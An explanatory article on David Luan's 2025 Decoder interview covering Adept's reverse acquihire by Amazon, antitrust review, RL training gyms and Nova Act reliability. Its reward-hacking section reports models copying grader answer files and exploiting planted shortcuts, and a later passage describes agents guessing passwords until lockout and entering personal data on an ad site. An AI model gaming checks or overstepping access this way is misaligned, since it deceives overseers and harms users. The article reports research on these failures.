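# David Luan's 2025 Decoder interview on AI agents

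## The interview, and how Luan came to Amazon from Adept

On 21 August 2025, *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge, published an interview with David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab in San Francisco. Nilay Patel usually hosts the podcast, but Alex Heath, then The Verge's deputy editor, hosted this episode. Heath and Luan recorded it less than a week after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model.

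Most of the conversation was about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking through a website, and reacting to the results. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Luan told Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that this teaches a model to imitate people but doesn't teach it what its own actions lead to, so agents need to be trained by trial and error in simulated workplaces. He thought poor reliability was what kept people from using agents, since the products of the day failed about one time in three. He also argued that the remaining research would cost so much that only very rich companies could finish it.

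Luan also used the argument about cost to explain his own career. Fourteen months earlier he had left Adept, a startup he co-founded, and taken most of its technical team to Amazon.

Luan said he had worked on AI for about 15 years. His earlier posts, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, included chief executive of the deep-learning company Dextro and director of AI at Axon. From 2017 to mid-2020 he led research and engineering at OpenAI, where his teams worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image systems CLIP and DALL-E. He then led Google's LLM effort, which produced PaLM. In 2022 he founded Adept with Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, two Google researchers who soon left Adept to start their own company.

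Luan told Heath that Adept was "the first AI agent startup" and that it "effectively" invented the computer-use agent, which operates ordinary software on a screen as a person would. He added that some good research came before. *World of Bits*, published by Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues in 2017, five years before Adept existed, came very close. It presented a platform on which agents completed tasks on web pages with keyboard and mouse actions. Adept can at most claim the first version fit for customers, and Luan made that narrower claim a moment later.

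Adept was certainly early, but whether it was the first startup to build agents depends on which of its contemporaries one counts. Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, placed it among "a crop of new companies" building digital assistants for business. Luan would presumably reply that the others were not building agents. He told Heath that the word "agent" was not yet a product category, and Adept tried out "large action models" before naming its first product Action Transformer.

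### The Adept deal

Adept raised $350 million in March 2023, at a reported valuation of $1 billion. A year later it was looking for a larger partner. Fortune (2024) covered its talks with Microsoft, and GeekWire named Meta as another candidate. Adept's agreement with Amazon became public on 28 June 2024. It followed a pattern that Microsoft had set that March with Inflection, a chatbot startup. Heath calls this a reverse acquihire, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company.

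Reverse acquihires follow much the same steps each time, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. The large company signs a non-exclusive licence for the startup's technology, and the startup often uses the fee to pay off its investors. The key employees resign and start work at the large company at once. The large company often also pays the startup not to sue over the loss of its staff. The startup continues as a separate but much reduced company.

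In Adept's case, Luan moved to Amazon with four people whom Amazon also described as co-founders: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. GeekWire printed the full internal memo in which Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's AGI work, gave the rest of the terms. Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. Luan reported to Prasad as head of the AGI Autonomy team and also took over an existing Amazon team that automated workflows. The AGI Lab, which Amazon formally set up in December 2024, grew out of this group.

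Amazon hired "close to" 66 percent of Adept's employees, a spokesperson told Heath for the July 2024 article *This is Big Tech's playbook for swallowing the AI industry*. The company told GeekWire that about 20 people would stay behind. If both figures are right, Adept had about 60 employees, well under the roughly 100 shown on LinkedIn. Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became its chief executive, and the company said it would focus on agent products, using the models it already had. It explained that its original plan would have meant spending "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". There is little public record of how the remaining business has done since 2024.

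Press reports put Amazon's licence fee at about $330 million. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put into Adept, and that Adept itself would receive around $25 million. Those sums exceed the reported fee, so either investors lost a fair amount or some of the money came from elsewhere, perhaps from cash Adept had not yet spent. The public figures do not show which. Some of Albergotti's sources said that Luan oversaw the repayment. A refund was a poor result for venture investors, who count on a few large wins to cover many failures.

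### Computing power and scarce talent

Luan joked to Heath that he hoped to be remembered for his research rather than for an innovation in deal structure. He then gave a fairly complete defence of the move.

Luan said that people want far more intelligence than AI companies can supply, so it is rational to spend enormous sums on the largest computing clusters and on the people able to use them. The extra spending is worthwhile, he argued, if it produces a model that can solve a whole new range of useful tasks. A lab that wants to be at the frontier of intelligence must also be at the frontier of computing power, and one that cannot keep up has to "pivot and go do something that is totally different".

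By Luan's account, Adept faced that choice by 2024. He said it had raised $450 million, somewhat more than Albergotti's figure. Heath put the largest cloud companies' 2025 capital spending at over $340 billion, and the two agreed that Adept's total was now "chump change". Luan counted four crucial research problems left on the way to AGI and said each would need a "two-digit billion-dollar" cluster. Even a $10 billion cluster would have cost more than twenty times everything Adept ever raised. Adept could have sold small models to businesses, or sent engineers to install agents built on other companies' models. Neither appealed to Luan, who said he had only ever wanted to build the smartest and most useful AI systems.

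The other half of the defence is a shortage of people. Luan thought there were fewer than 150 in the world whom he would trust to direct a giant training budget, and perhaps 500 more who would be very valuable working alongside them. He attributed the shortage to the nature of the work. A team writing a word processor can divide it up, with one engineer working on the save function and another on cloud storage. A frontier model is a single product, and a decision in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, changes the effect of colleagues' decisions at later stages, often unpredictably. Adding people of middling skill can make matters worse. Luan favoured a tiny team with a great deal of computing power, and he considered the very high pay for such people rational. He also said that a newcomer can reach the frontier in three or four years, which he found counterintuitive given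 the shortage. If he is right, the shortage could ease fairly quickly.

Later reporting mostly supports what Luan said about money. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that even founders with famous names and billions in funding struggle against the incumbents' computing power, data and tolerance for losses. When staff left Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, Fortune (2026) listed limited access to large clusters as a possible factor, although a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's employees thought pay mattered more.

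Investors have since become willing to back small independent labs on a much larger scale. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that Discovery Loop, a 43-person company he had co-founded that August, had raised $1.2 billion in its first round, more than two and a half times Adept's lifetime total. Dean wrote that the team was already running experiments on a par with those of much larger organisations. The money would still not buy one of the clusters Luan described, but it suggests that a small team can put off the choice Adept faced for longer than it could in 2024.

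Luan's account also leaves out the option of staying independent while taking a large company's money, as Anthropic did with investments of up to $8 billion from Amazon itself. It is unknown whether anyone would have offered Adept such terms, and its search for a partner suggests it was in a weak bargaining position. Luan also didn't tell Heath what the four research problems were, so listeners couldn't judge whether each one needs such an expensive cluster.

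### Antitrust review and the employees left behind

Antitrust law is the usual explanation for why Amazon hired Adept's people and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US authorities before buying shares, assets or control above a certain size. Hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't require notification. Heath argued in 2024 that the Adept deal was an acquisition in disguise. Amazon maintained that it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Albergotti found that at least plausible, because Amazon could have just hired the staff, and the payment spared the founders from leaving their backers with a loss, which matters to people who may want to raise money again.

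Heath asked whether Amazon would have bought Adept outright if there had been no antitrust scrutiny. Luan declined to answer, saying, "I can't speak to general motivations and deal structuring," and repeated the joke about being a research innovator.

Whether the deal harmed competition is a separate question from how the parties structured it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In a September 2026 analysis that mentions Adept, the National Association of Attorneys General explained that for a startup the test depends on whether the firm would have grown into a real rival on its own, which nobody can observe. If Adept could not afford frontier research, as Luan's defence holds, it was not going to be much of a rival at the frontier, and its loss did little harm to competition. The association's analysis includes a similar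 precedent, a Supreme Court case about a coal producer whose past output overstated its strength because its reserves were depleted or already committed.

But if fewer than 150 people in the world can direct the training of a frontier model, a company that hires several of them at once takes people its rivals cannot easily replace. Mark Meador, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly warned in a speech cited in WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) that firms may hire talent to keep it from competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". The American Action Forum, which is sceptical of heavy enforcement, counters that such harm is hard to argue if the employees are free to leave. Adept's co-founders evidently were, since Elsen left Amazon after four months, and Odena and Nye after about a year.

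Another objection is that reverse acquihires can hurt employees. People join a startup partly because of its founders, often for shares that may turn out to be worthless, and a reverse acquihire can suddenly remove those founders. After Google hired away the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf, staff wept at a company meeting because "they have families and they got nothing", according to an executive quoted by OODAloop. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes a similar scene at Character.AI, where about 100 employees questioned the general counsel, who had become interim chief executive, days after the founders had gone to Google in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

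Luan did not dispute the problem. He told Heath that such deals change the calculation for anyone thinking of joining a startup, and that this was new for Silicon Valley. He said the founder must want to look after the team and see that everyone is treated "pro rata and equally". That standard is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the founder's goodwill. It is also hard to check whether Adept met it, because Albergotti reported what the investors and the company would get but gave no figure for employees' shares.

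The FTC has been interested in these deals since 2024 but has so far brought no public case over Adept. In the summer of 2024, it sent Amazon questions about the arrangement. Senator Ron Wyden also asked for an investigation and predicted that such deals would be "the playbook until the FTC really starts digging", The Independent reported. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used these deals to avoid merger review. Regulators had by then scrutinised several of them, including Adept's, but had not undone any, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The following month, a group of senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

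The FTC's language grew sharper in March, when its top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The agency also asked for public comment on its notification rules that month, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the request included questions about these deals. In June, Ferguson told an audience, "We are actively studying whether the tools we have are sufficient right now" (MLex, 2026).

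The inquiry furthest along is the Justice Department's investigation into whether the chipmaker Nvidia structured its licensing and hiring deal with Groq, a smaller chip designer, to avoid review. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes fines as possible and a forced reversal as unlikely. Reversing the Adept deal would make little sense now, because most of the co-founders who went to Amazon have left.

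### What followed at Amazon

Luan told Heath that his team chose Amazon because they needed a backer that would "fight all the way to the end". He stayed at Amazon for about twenty months.

The first change came in December 2025. In a memo to employees that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy said Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the company's cloud business, would lead a new organisation combining AI models, chip design and quantum computing. Prasad, who had brought Luan in, was leaving at the end of the year. Pieter Abbeel took charge of the frontier model research team, which builds Amazon's base models. Abbeel, a robotics and machine-learning researcher, had joined Amazon in 2024 through a similar deal with the startup Covariant.

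In February 2026 Luan announced on LinkedIn that he would leave at the end of that week "to cook up something new". He wrote that Amazon had offered him chances to take on more areas but that, with AGI so close, he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He did not complain of too little computing power or wavering support, and said the team would be in great hands with DeSantis. By then four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon had left, leaving only Szot, according to GeekWire's review of their LinkedIn profiles.

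In July Amazon closed the San Francisco site during layoffs across its AGI organisation. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of the former Adept employees had already left. Amazon told GeekWire that its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel, and Nova Act, the browser-agent service that came out of Luan's group, stayed on sale. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* was harsher, arguing that Amazon had given up on a race it never led and would make its money selling infrastructure and agents to others. An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that building large models "remains one of the most important things we're working on".

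The evidence does not fully support the harsher reading. Amazon kept a frontier research team and expected to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, though that figure also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. If Luan meant only that Amazon would keep paying to compete in frontier AI, he has been right so far. But a good part of the money backs another company's models, through Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Luan had said he left Adept so that his own team would get the chance to solve the remaining problems, and most of that team's leaders had left before the site closed.

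His departure is also in some tension with the argument about computing power. If only companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars on clusters can compete at the frontier, his leaving one of the few that can do so needs some explanation. The only explanation in Luan's post was "I have a bet for what's next." He may have joined or found another rich backer, or he may now think that the next problem is cheaper to solve than the four he had in mind in 2025. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a new company or employer.

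## Training agents by trial and error

Language models still make things up, and Heath told Luan he found the idea of giving one access to his bank account or a science lab "terrifying." He asked whether language models would be enough for agents or whether researchers had more work to do.

Luan answered that agents need more than next-word prediction. Researchers call that method imitation learning, or behavioral cloning, because the model learns to copy recorded human behaviour. In Luan's view, such a model learns which word usually comes next but never why. That is fine for chat, and some randomness is even welcome in creative writing. But an agent has to make decisions, so it must know that "if I do X, the consequence of it is Y". Luan thought an agent could never learn this from more copying and had to learn it by acting and seeing what happens.

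Luan borrowed an analogy from his friend Andrej Karpathy, who worked on *World of Bits*. Nobody would train an agent to play tennis by having it spend 99 percent of its time watching tennis videos and 1 percent playing. Karpathy, however, has doubts about the method Luan favours. In a post that the news site Dataconomy quoted, he wrote that he was "bullish on environments" for agents to practise in but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically".

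The weakest step in Luan's argument is the claim that copying cannot teach consequences. People often write about cause and effect, and a model that predicts their writing well picks up some of it. Luan's own lab at Amazon found evidence of this. *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* reports that a model improved on internal tests of web tasks after extra training on maths and coding problems, with no web tasks included.

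Other work from the lab supports Luan. Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* describes a model that did well on school maths problems in plain text but much worse when it had to click a box and type the answers on a web page. About one pass of trial-and-error training over a few thousand such pages closed most of the gap, and the model also improved on web-page questions about history, law and medicine. The write-up gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, the result suggests that a model can have knowledge that it fails to use when it has to act. This is a weaker claim than Luan's, but it is enough to justify his research.

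### How a gym works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that lead to a reward more likely. Luan's lab did this in gyms, simulated programs or websites where an agent practises tasks and receives a score. The name comes from OpenAI Gym, an early collection of video games and robotics problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Luan wanted to replace those toy problems with office work, using imitations of customer databases, accounting software, medical records and design programs.

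Booking a flight, one of Luan's own examples, would go roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a goal that suits the gym, such as booking the cheapest non-stop flight from Boston to Denver on 3 March for a particular passenger.
2. It works through the simulated travel site. After each click or piece of typing it sees the changed page and chooses its next action.
3. When it stops, a checking program called a verifier looks in the site's database for exactly one new booking, with the right flight, date and passenger, and confirms that nothing else has changed.
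4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if everything is correct and 0 if not.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts.

One widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so in simplified form each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore can't be too easy or too hard, and Amazon suggests concentrating on those the model currently completes about 30 to 70 percent of the time.

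Rewards can also give partial credit. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of ordering a beef burger without onions, where the agent gets half the reward for the burger and half for leaving out the onions. Partial credit helps with long tasks, since an agent that gets almost everything right but makes a mistake near the end should not unlearn the correct steps.

Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes gyms that cover dozens of application domains and thousands of individual tasks. Many of the tasks train mundane skills. In one, a calendar shifts or redraws itself while the agent is choosing a date. In another, a drop-down menu appears to change before the underlying system registers the choice. The verifier for sending an e-mail checks that exactly one new e-mail record exists and that no unrelated record has changed, regardless of what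 the agent appears to have clicked. In PodRocket's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), Laster, the engineer who led the work on gyms, argued for faithful copies of websites over thousands of basic ones.

Luan told Heath that the model sets its own goals. Amazon's training recipe emphasizes careful task design and does not mention self-set goals. "Buy a shirt" is too vague to be a good task. Buying the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M is better because it requires the agent to search, filter and compare.

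Luan also thought Amazon had an unusual supply of material for gyms. He said useful web text was running out and was unsuitable for training agents anyway, because they need private data and examples of people doing multistep work reliably. Amazon has an internal team for almost every operation a large company performs, including medical clinics (One Medical), procurement and cloud computing. In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), a researcher at the lab, described working with internal customers and outside partners to find out where agents fail, then feeding those failures back into training. Neither Mishra nor Luan said how many Amazon workflows became gyms.

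Amazon had a real advantage, but other companies can get similar material by working with software makers. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the field for Epoch AI's newsletter, point to partnerships such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, which probably involve some joint work on training tasks.

### The comparison with Go

Luan called his lab's method "large-scale self-play". Self-play originally meant that a model learns by playing against copies of itself. Luan's example was DeepMind's work on the board game Go in the mid-2010s. The program played itself repeatedly in simulation, received a reward whenever it found a strategy that beat an earlier version, and eventually made moves no human had seen.

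Luan doesn't mention that the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and only then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the earlier version. AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence for self-play, but the earlier version is the closer parallel to Luan's agents, which also begin as models that have learned from human material.

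But AlphaGo Zero depended on features of Go that office work mostly lacks. Go has exact rules, so a simulator can reproduce the game perfectly. Each game also has a clear winner, which a program can easily determine. Success is harder to check for a task like filing an expense report. As Mishra pointed out, an agent might file the report correctly but also send the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter, and a check of the report alone would miss the letter.

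An agent learning Go can also play against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Accounting software does not become harder when an agent gets good at depreciation, so someone has to supply harder tasks. Amazon uses a program that selects tasks based on recent success rates. That is sensible, but calling it self-play stretches the term, and success at Go is only limited evidence that agents will become superhuman at office work. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* makes much the same comparison with chess. Mishra was more careful, telling his audience that RL "worked when the world was a game".

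### Rewards with no automatic check

Luan gave Heath two different descriptions of the rewards. When he explained the gyms, he described a model learning from questions with definite answers, such as whether it had done the depreciation correctly. This is RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines whether the agent did the task. Later he listed RL with verifiable rewards as an existing stage of AI progress and said the next stage would be agents, "especially agents without verifiable rewards".

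The two passages are compatible if the gyms were a starting point and Luan hoped to move on to work that no program can check. He did not explain how he would make that move. Much valuable office work cannot be checked by a program. For example, a program can confirm that a sales presentation has ten slides, but whether it would persuade a customer is a matter of judgement.

The usual substitute is another AI model acting as judge, and such judges make mistakes. When Cao and colleagues tested an agent in their simulated apps, an AI judge looking at the screen put its success rate at 71.81 percent, while code that inspected the app's records put it at 48.99 percent. In one case the judge missed that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a phone simulator, reports that a manual review of 118 runs on real devices found that the AI judge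 had got 12 of them wrong.

These errors do more damage in training than in an ordinary test, because an agent rewarded for booking the wrong stops will book them more often. Amazon's published gyms mostly rely on checking the software's records, so they do not show that the lab had solved the harder problem Luan thought could bring it to the frontier.

### Reward hacking

Even with an automatic check, a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. People who build or buy gyms consistently told Barber and Denain that they cared most about a gym's resistance to reward hacking, although models had come to do it less over the previous year.

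*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The models worked with files and a command line on four kinds of task, including processing data and searching logs, with ten versions of each. One task, finding certain entries in a large log, takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 came across a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps.

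Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training is the most relevant result for Luan's method. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases. R1-Zero, whose later training was RL, did so in 13.9 percent. The gap was similar on all four kinds of task. Because this is only one pair of models and their entire later training differs, Thaman treats the result as an association rather than the isolated effect of RL.

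The study also suggests that people who build gyms can reduce these shortcuts. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average rate of shortcuts across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with no significant loss in the number of tasks they completed. But the rate rose again on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took a few on the hard ones.

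Reward hacking persists in newer models. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but was useless on fresh data. Reward hacking occurred in 57.1 percent of runs. An explicit rule against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. These figures are not comparable with Thaman's, because tasks with a planted shortcut naturally produce higher rates.

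Both studies tested finished models, but reward hacking also occurs during training. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents looked up the correct fix in a project's version history or copied working code left elsewhere in the files. The researchers deleted the histories and spare copies. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), removing known shortcuts beforehand is not enough, because as agents improve, they find others that nobody anticipated.

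An agent that uses a program only through a web browser cannot open the grader's files, so Amazon's gyms probably offer fewer shortcuts than a coding gym. Forbidding unrelated changes to the database also helps. But a verifier can check only the conditions its designers thought to write down.

### From the simulator to real software

An agent may also master a gym but then fail on the real program. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging, though the tests are small. Cao and colleagues used a code-writing model to build simple copies of mini-apps, the small services that run inside the Chinese app WeChat. They trained an agent with RL on 969 tasks in the copies, then tested it on 149 different tasks in the live apps. People judged the results. The agent completed 63 tasks, up from 55 before the RL.

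The same agent completed 61 tasks after practising on the live apps, two fewer than after practising on copies. That difference is too small to show that copies are better, and practice on the live apps also had to rely on an AI judge for its rewards. The result does suggest that practising on copies, which was much cheaper, can be about as useful. The agent still failed at more than half of the tasks.

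*MobileGym* compared results in its simulator with results on a real phone. The two differed by 1.7 percentage points before training and 3.8 points after. The test covered 59 tasks and left out 189 that the agent consistently failed, and the paper describes it as an existence proof rather than a full study. In an Amazon article, Mishra made the broader claim that skills from one simulated environment transfer to others, but Amazon published no data with the article.

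Mishra's talk gives clearer examples of what can go wrong. In an early training run, an agent entered an expense correctly, then found that its session had expired and guessed at the password until the account was locked. In a second run, it clicked the "Submit" button in an advertisement and began typing personal details into another website. Mishra's remedy was to add expired sessions, pop-ups and slow pages to the gyms, and to penalise dangerous steps even when the task succeeds. A later agent in the same situation handed control back to the user, though this was a demonstration and not a measured success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can learn caution in gyms if the builders include the right kinds of problems.

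### Whether a new recipe helps latecomers

Luan argued that every change in how companies train models gives newcomers an opening, because the old methods become "baggage" for the leaders. He said Google caught up when models began to handle images as well as text, and DeepSeek caught up by going straight to reasoning models. In his view, Amazon could reach the frontier if it worked out how to train agents before everyone else, even though its Nova models were not among the best.

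But the leading labs were already using much of this approach. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. The Decoder's *Nova Act is Amazon's foray into agentic AI that navigates your browser* (2025), published four months before the interview, noted that OpenAI had also used RL for its computer-using agent. Luan was right that LLMs get most of their training from text, but by August 2025 his contrast between LLMs that copy and agents that practise no longer described the leading labs very well. When Heath asked how unusual the approach was, Luan's main answer was that his team cared about the problem far more than others did.

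Other labs could also buy gyms. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent. At that price, three hundred would cost about $6 million, very little compared with the clusters Luan thought necessary. Better copies cost more. One person told Barber and Denain that a copy of a program as complex as Slack cost around $300,000. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a startup that sells gyms, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

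The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. An investor's estimate in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put the company's actual spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even at the lower figure, Amazon had a serious competitor in agent training.

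A market in gyms makes it easier for a newcomer to start but harder to stay ahead, since rivals can buy the same gyms. Buying gyms may also be easier than training agents in them. One founder of a company that sells gyms told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer training on worked examples, because large-scale RL is so hard to run. If that is typical, a change in training method can favour the leaders, who have the engineers and computing power to adopt it quickly.

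DeepSeek is the best example supporting Luan's view, but OpenAI had released a reasoning model first, and DeepSeek already had a strong base model to build on. Amazon's own method for training agents also starts with a base model that reasons well, so a company with a weaker one starts behind. Luan may still have been right that a new method gives latecomers a chance to catch up, but there is much less evidence that it lets them overtake the leaders.

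It is also hard to tell whether the recent improvement in agents came more from practice in gyms or from better general models. Nova Act's success rates cannot separate the two, because Amazon trained the model together with the software that controls the browser. A proper test would train two copies each of a weaker and a stronger general model with the same amount of computing power, one copy in gyms and the other on general material such as maths and code. It would then count how many whole tasks each copy completed in real software that none of the gyms had imitated. If the weaker model with gym training beat the stronger one without it, that would be good evidence for Luan's recipe. If the stronger model won without gym training and gained little from it, general ability would be the better explanation. Amazon could partly answer the question by publishing results for Nova 2 Lite, the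 model on which it built Nova Act, before and after gym training.

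## Reliability: Nova Act, Alexa Plus and consumer agents

Luan described his work at Amazon as building "normcore agents". He meant agents that handle dull, low-level workflows and succeed more than 99 percent of the time, which he thought were more valuable than impressive products that fail one time in three. He told Heath that he felt for people who kept hearing that agents were the future, tried one and found that it didn't work. He said browser agents were also slow, taking four times as long as they should. That spring, he had told VentureBeat that if an agent updating a customer record deletes your database one time in ten, "you're probably never going to use it again".

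Some evidence supports Luan's view that unreliability keeps people from using agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But they note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes, because a programmer reviews the work before it takes effect. Unreliability is a much bigger obstacle when nobody checks the work. Luan's customers wanted to run the same job many times without supervision, so his explanation fits them better than it fits the public.

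### How Nova Act works

Amazon released Nova Act as a research preview for developers in March 2025, opened it to selected customers that summer and put it on general sale on 2 December.

The agent works from screenshots. AWS's service card *Amazon Nova Act* (2025) explains that the software sends the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model reasons about what to do and returns an action, such as a click. After a safety check, the software performs the action, takes another screenshot and repeats the process until the model decides it has finished.

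Even a simple task takes many steps. Ashizawa's *Web browser operation automation AI agent can be built!* (2025) includes the full log of a demonstration in which the agent looked for a flight on a fictional travel site. The agent needed nine clicks, including two to move the calendar from December to February, and checked after each one that it had worked.

Amazon designed Nova Act so that developers could split a job into small instructions with ordinary Python code between them, though they can also describe the whole job in one instruction. To book a hotel, for example, one instruction might tell the agent to search for rooms, and a second might tell it to choose the cheapest with free cancellation. A few lines of code would then compare the date and price on the page with the customer's request, and stop the script if they differed. The agent clicks on the password field and ordinary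 code types the password, so the model never sees it.

This makes the job more reliable. A short instruction leaves less room for misunderstanding. Code does the same thing every time, and a check partway through can catch a mistake before the agent pays for the wrong room. Developers can also reword a single step until it works. In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an Amazon product manager said it was "a real pain" to sit through 30 steps to retest one.

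This approach is less general, because the developer has to know in advance how the job should go and a different job needs a different script. The AWS service card describes a related trade-off. A broader instruction is more likely to keep working when a website changes, but it can also be more ambiguous and therefore less reliable.

Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, went furthest towards predictability. Amazon says the agent works through a software test once while the system records what it does. Later runs are three times faster and replay the recording without AI, which accounts for much of the system's reliability. The system also adapts when the website changes.

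Nova Act is more flexible than older automation scripts, which can break when a button moves. The password manager 1Password got the same Nova Act instruction to handle logins on hundreds of different websites.

### Why long tasks fail

Luan told Heath that some companies had automated "93-step QA workflows", meaning software tests, with a single Nova Act script. He may have been mixing up two customers. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* attributes the 93 steps to Rackspace Technology and Alvee Health, which were using Nova Act to register people for public benefits. Nova Act also carried out the steps from one instruction, so this was not an example of splitting a job into small pieces. Amazon called the steps reliable but gave no success rate.

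A job that long requires very high accuracy at each step. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent cannot retry a failed step, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 93 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 99.945% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step would fail more than half of 93-step jobs. To complete 95 percent of them, it could make only about one mistake in 1,800 steps. To meet Luan's target of completing 99 percent, it could make only about one in 9,250.

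Real agents can do better than this, partly because their mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a form may get five fields wrong at once, which spoils one job instead of five. At the same error rate per step, more jobs therefore succeed than the formula predicts.

Retries help even more. Suppose a check detects every failed step and the agent tries that step once more, again with a 99 percent chance of success. Each step then fails only once in 10,000 times, and the 93-step job succeeds about 99 percent of the time. If the check misses one failure in ten, the job's success rate drops to about 90 percent. Retrying is useless if the agent can't operate a particular date picker, and dangerous if the step was a payment that actually went through.

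The other remedy is to hand the job to a person. Nova Act lets developers set points where the agent asks someone to take over or approve its work, for instance through Slack. This works well only if the agent can detect when it is failing. If an agent completes 90 jobs out of 100 and hands over the other ten, the company gets 100 finished jobs with ten interruptions. But if it hands over five and botches five without detecting the errors, someone has to check every job it reported as complete.

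### Amazon's success rates

When Amazon introduced Nova Act in March 2025, it published results from its own testing on three benchmarks of whether a model can find and use items on a screen. Nova Act scored 0.939 on the benchmark involving text, against 0.900 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.883 for OpenAI's computer-using agent. It also led on the one involving icons, with 0.879 against 0.854 and 0.806. On the third, GroundUI Web, it scored 0.805, slightly behind both rivals.

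These tests measure single interactions. Amazon also reported scores above 90 percent on internal tests of awkward items such as drop-down menus, and said the best models completed 30 to 60 percent of whole tasks in a browser. The two ranges are not comparable, because a whole task can require many interactions. An agent that got each interaction right 93.9 percent of the time would complete a ten-step task about 53 percent of the time, which is within the range Amazon gave for other models. TechCrunch pointed out that Amazon had left out more common tests of agents, such as WebVoyager, which sets whole tasks on websites.

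By August Luan had figures for whole workflows. He told Heath that several companies were seeing "95-plus percent reliability", compared with an average of 60 percent for other agents. Amazon claimed only "90%+" for early customers in its announcement that summer, so Luan was probably talking about the more successful ones.

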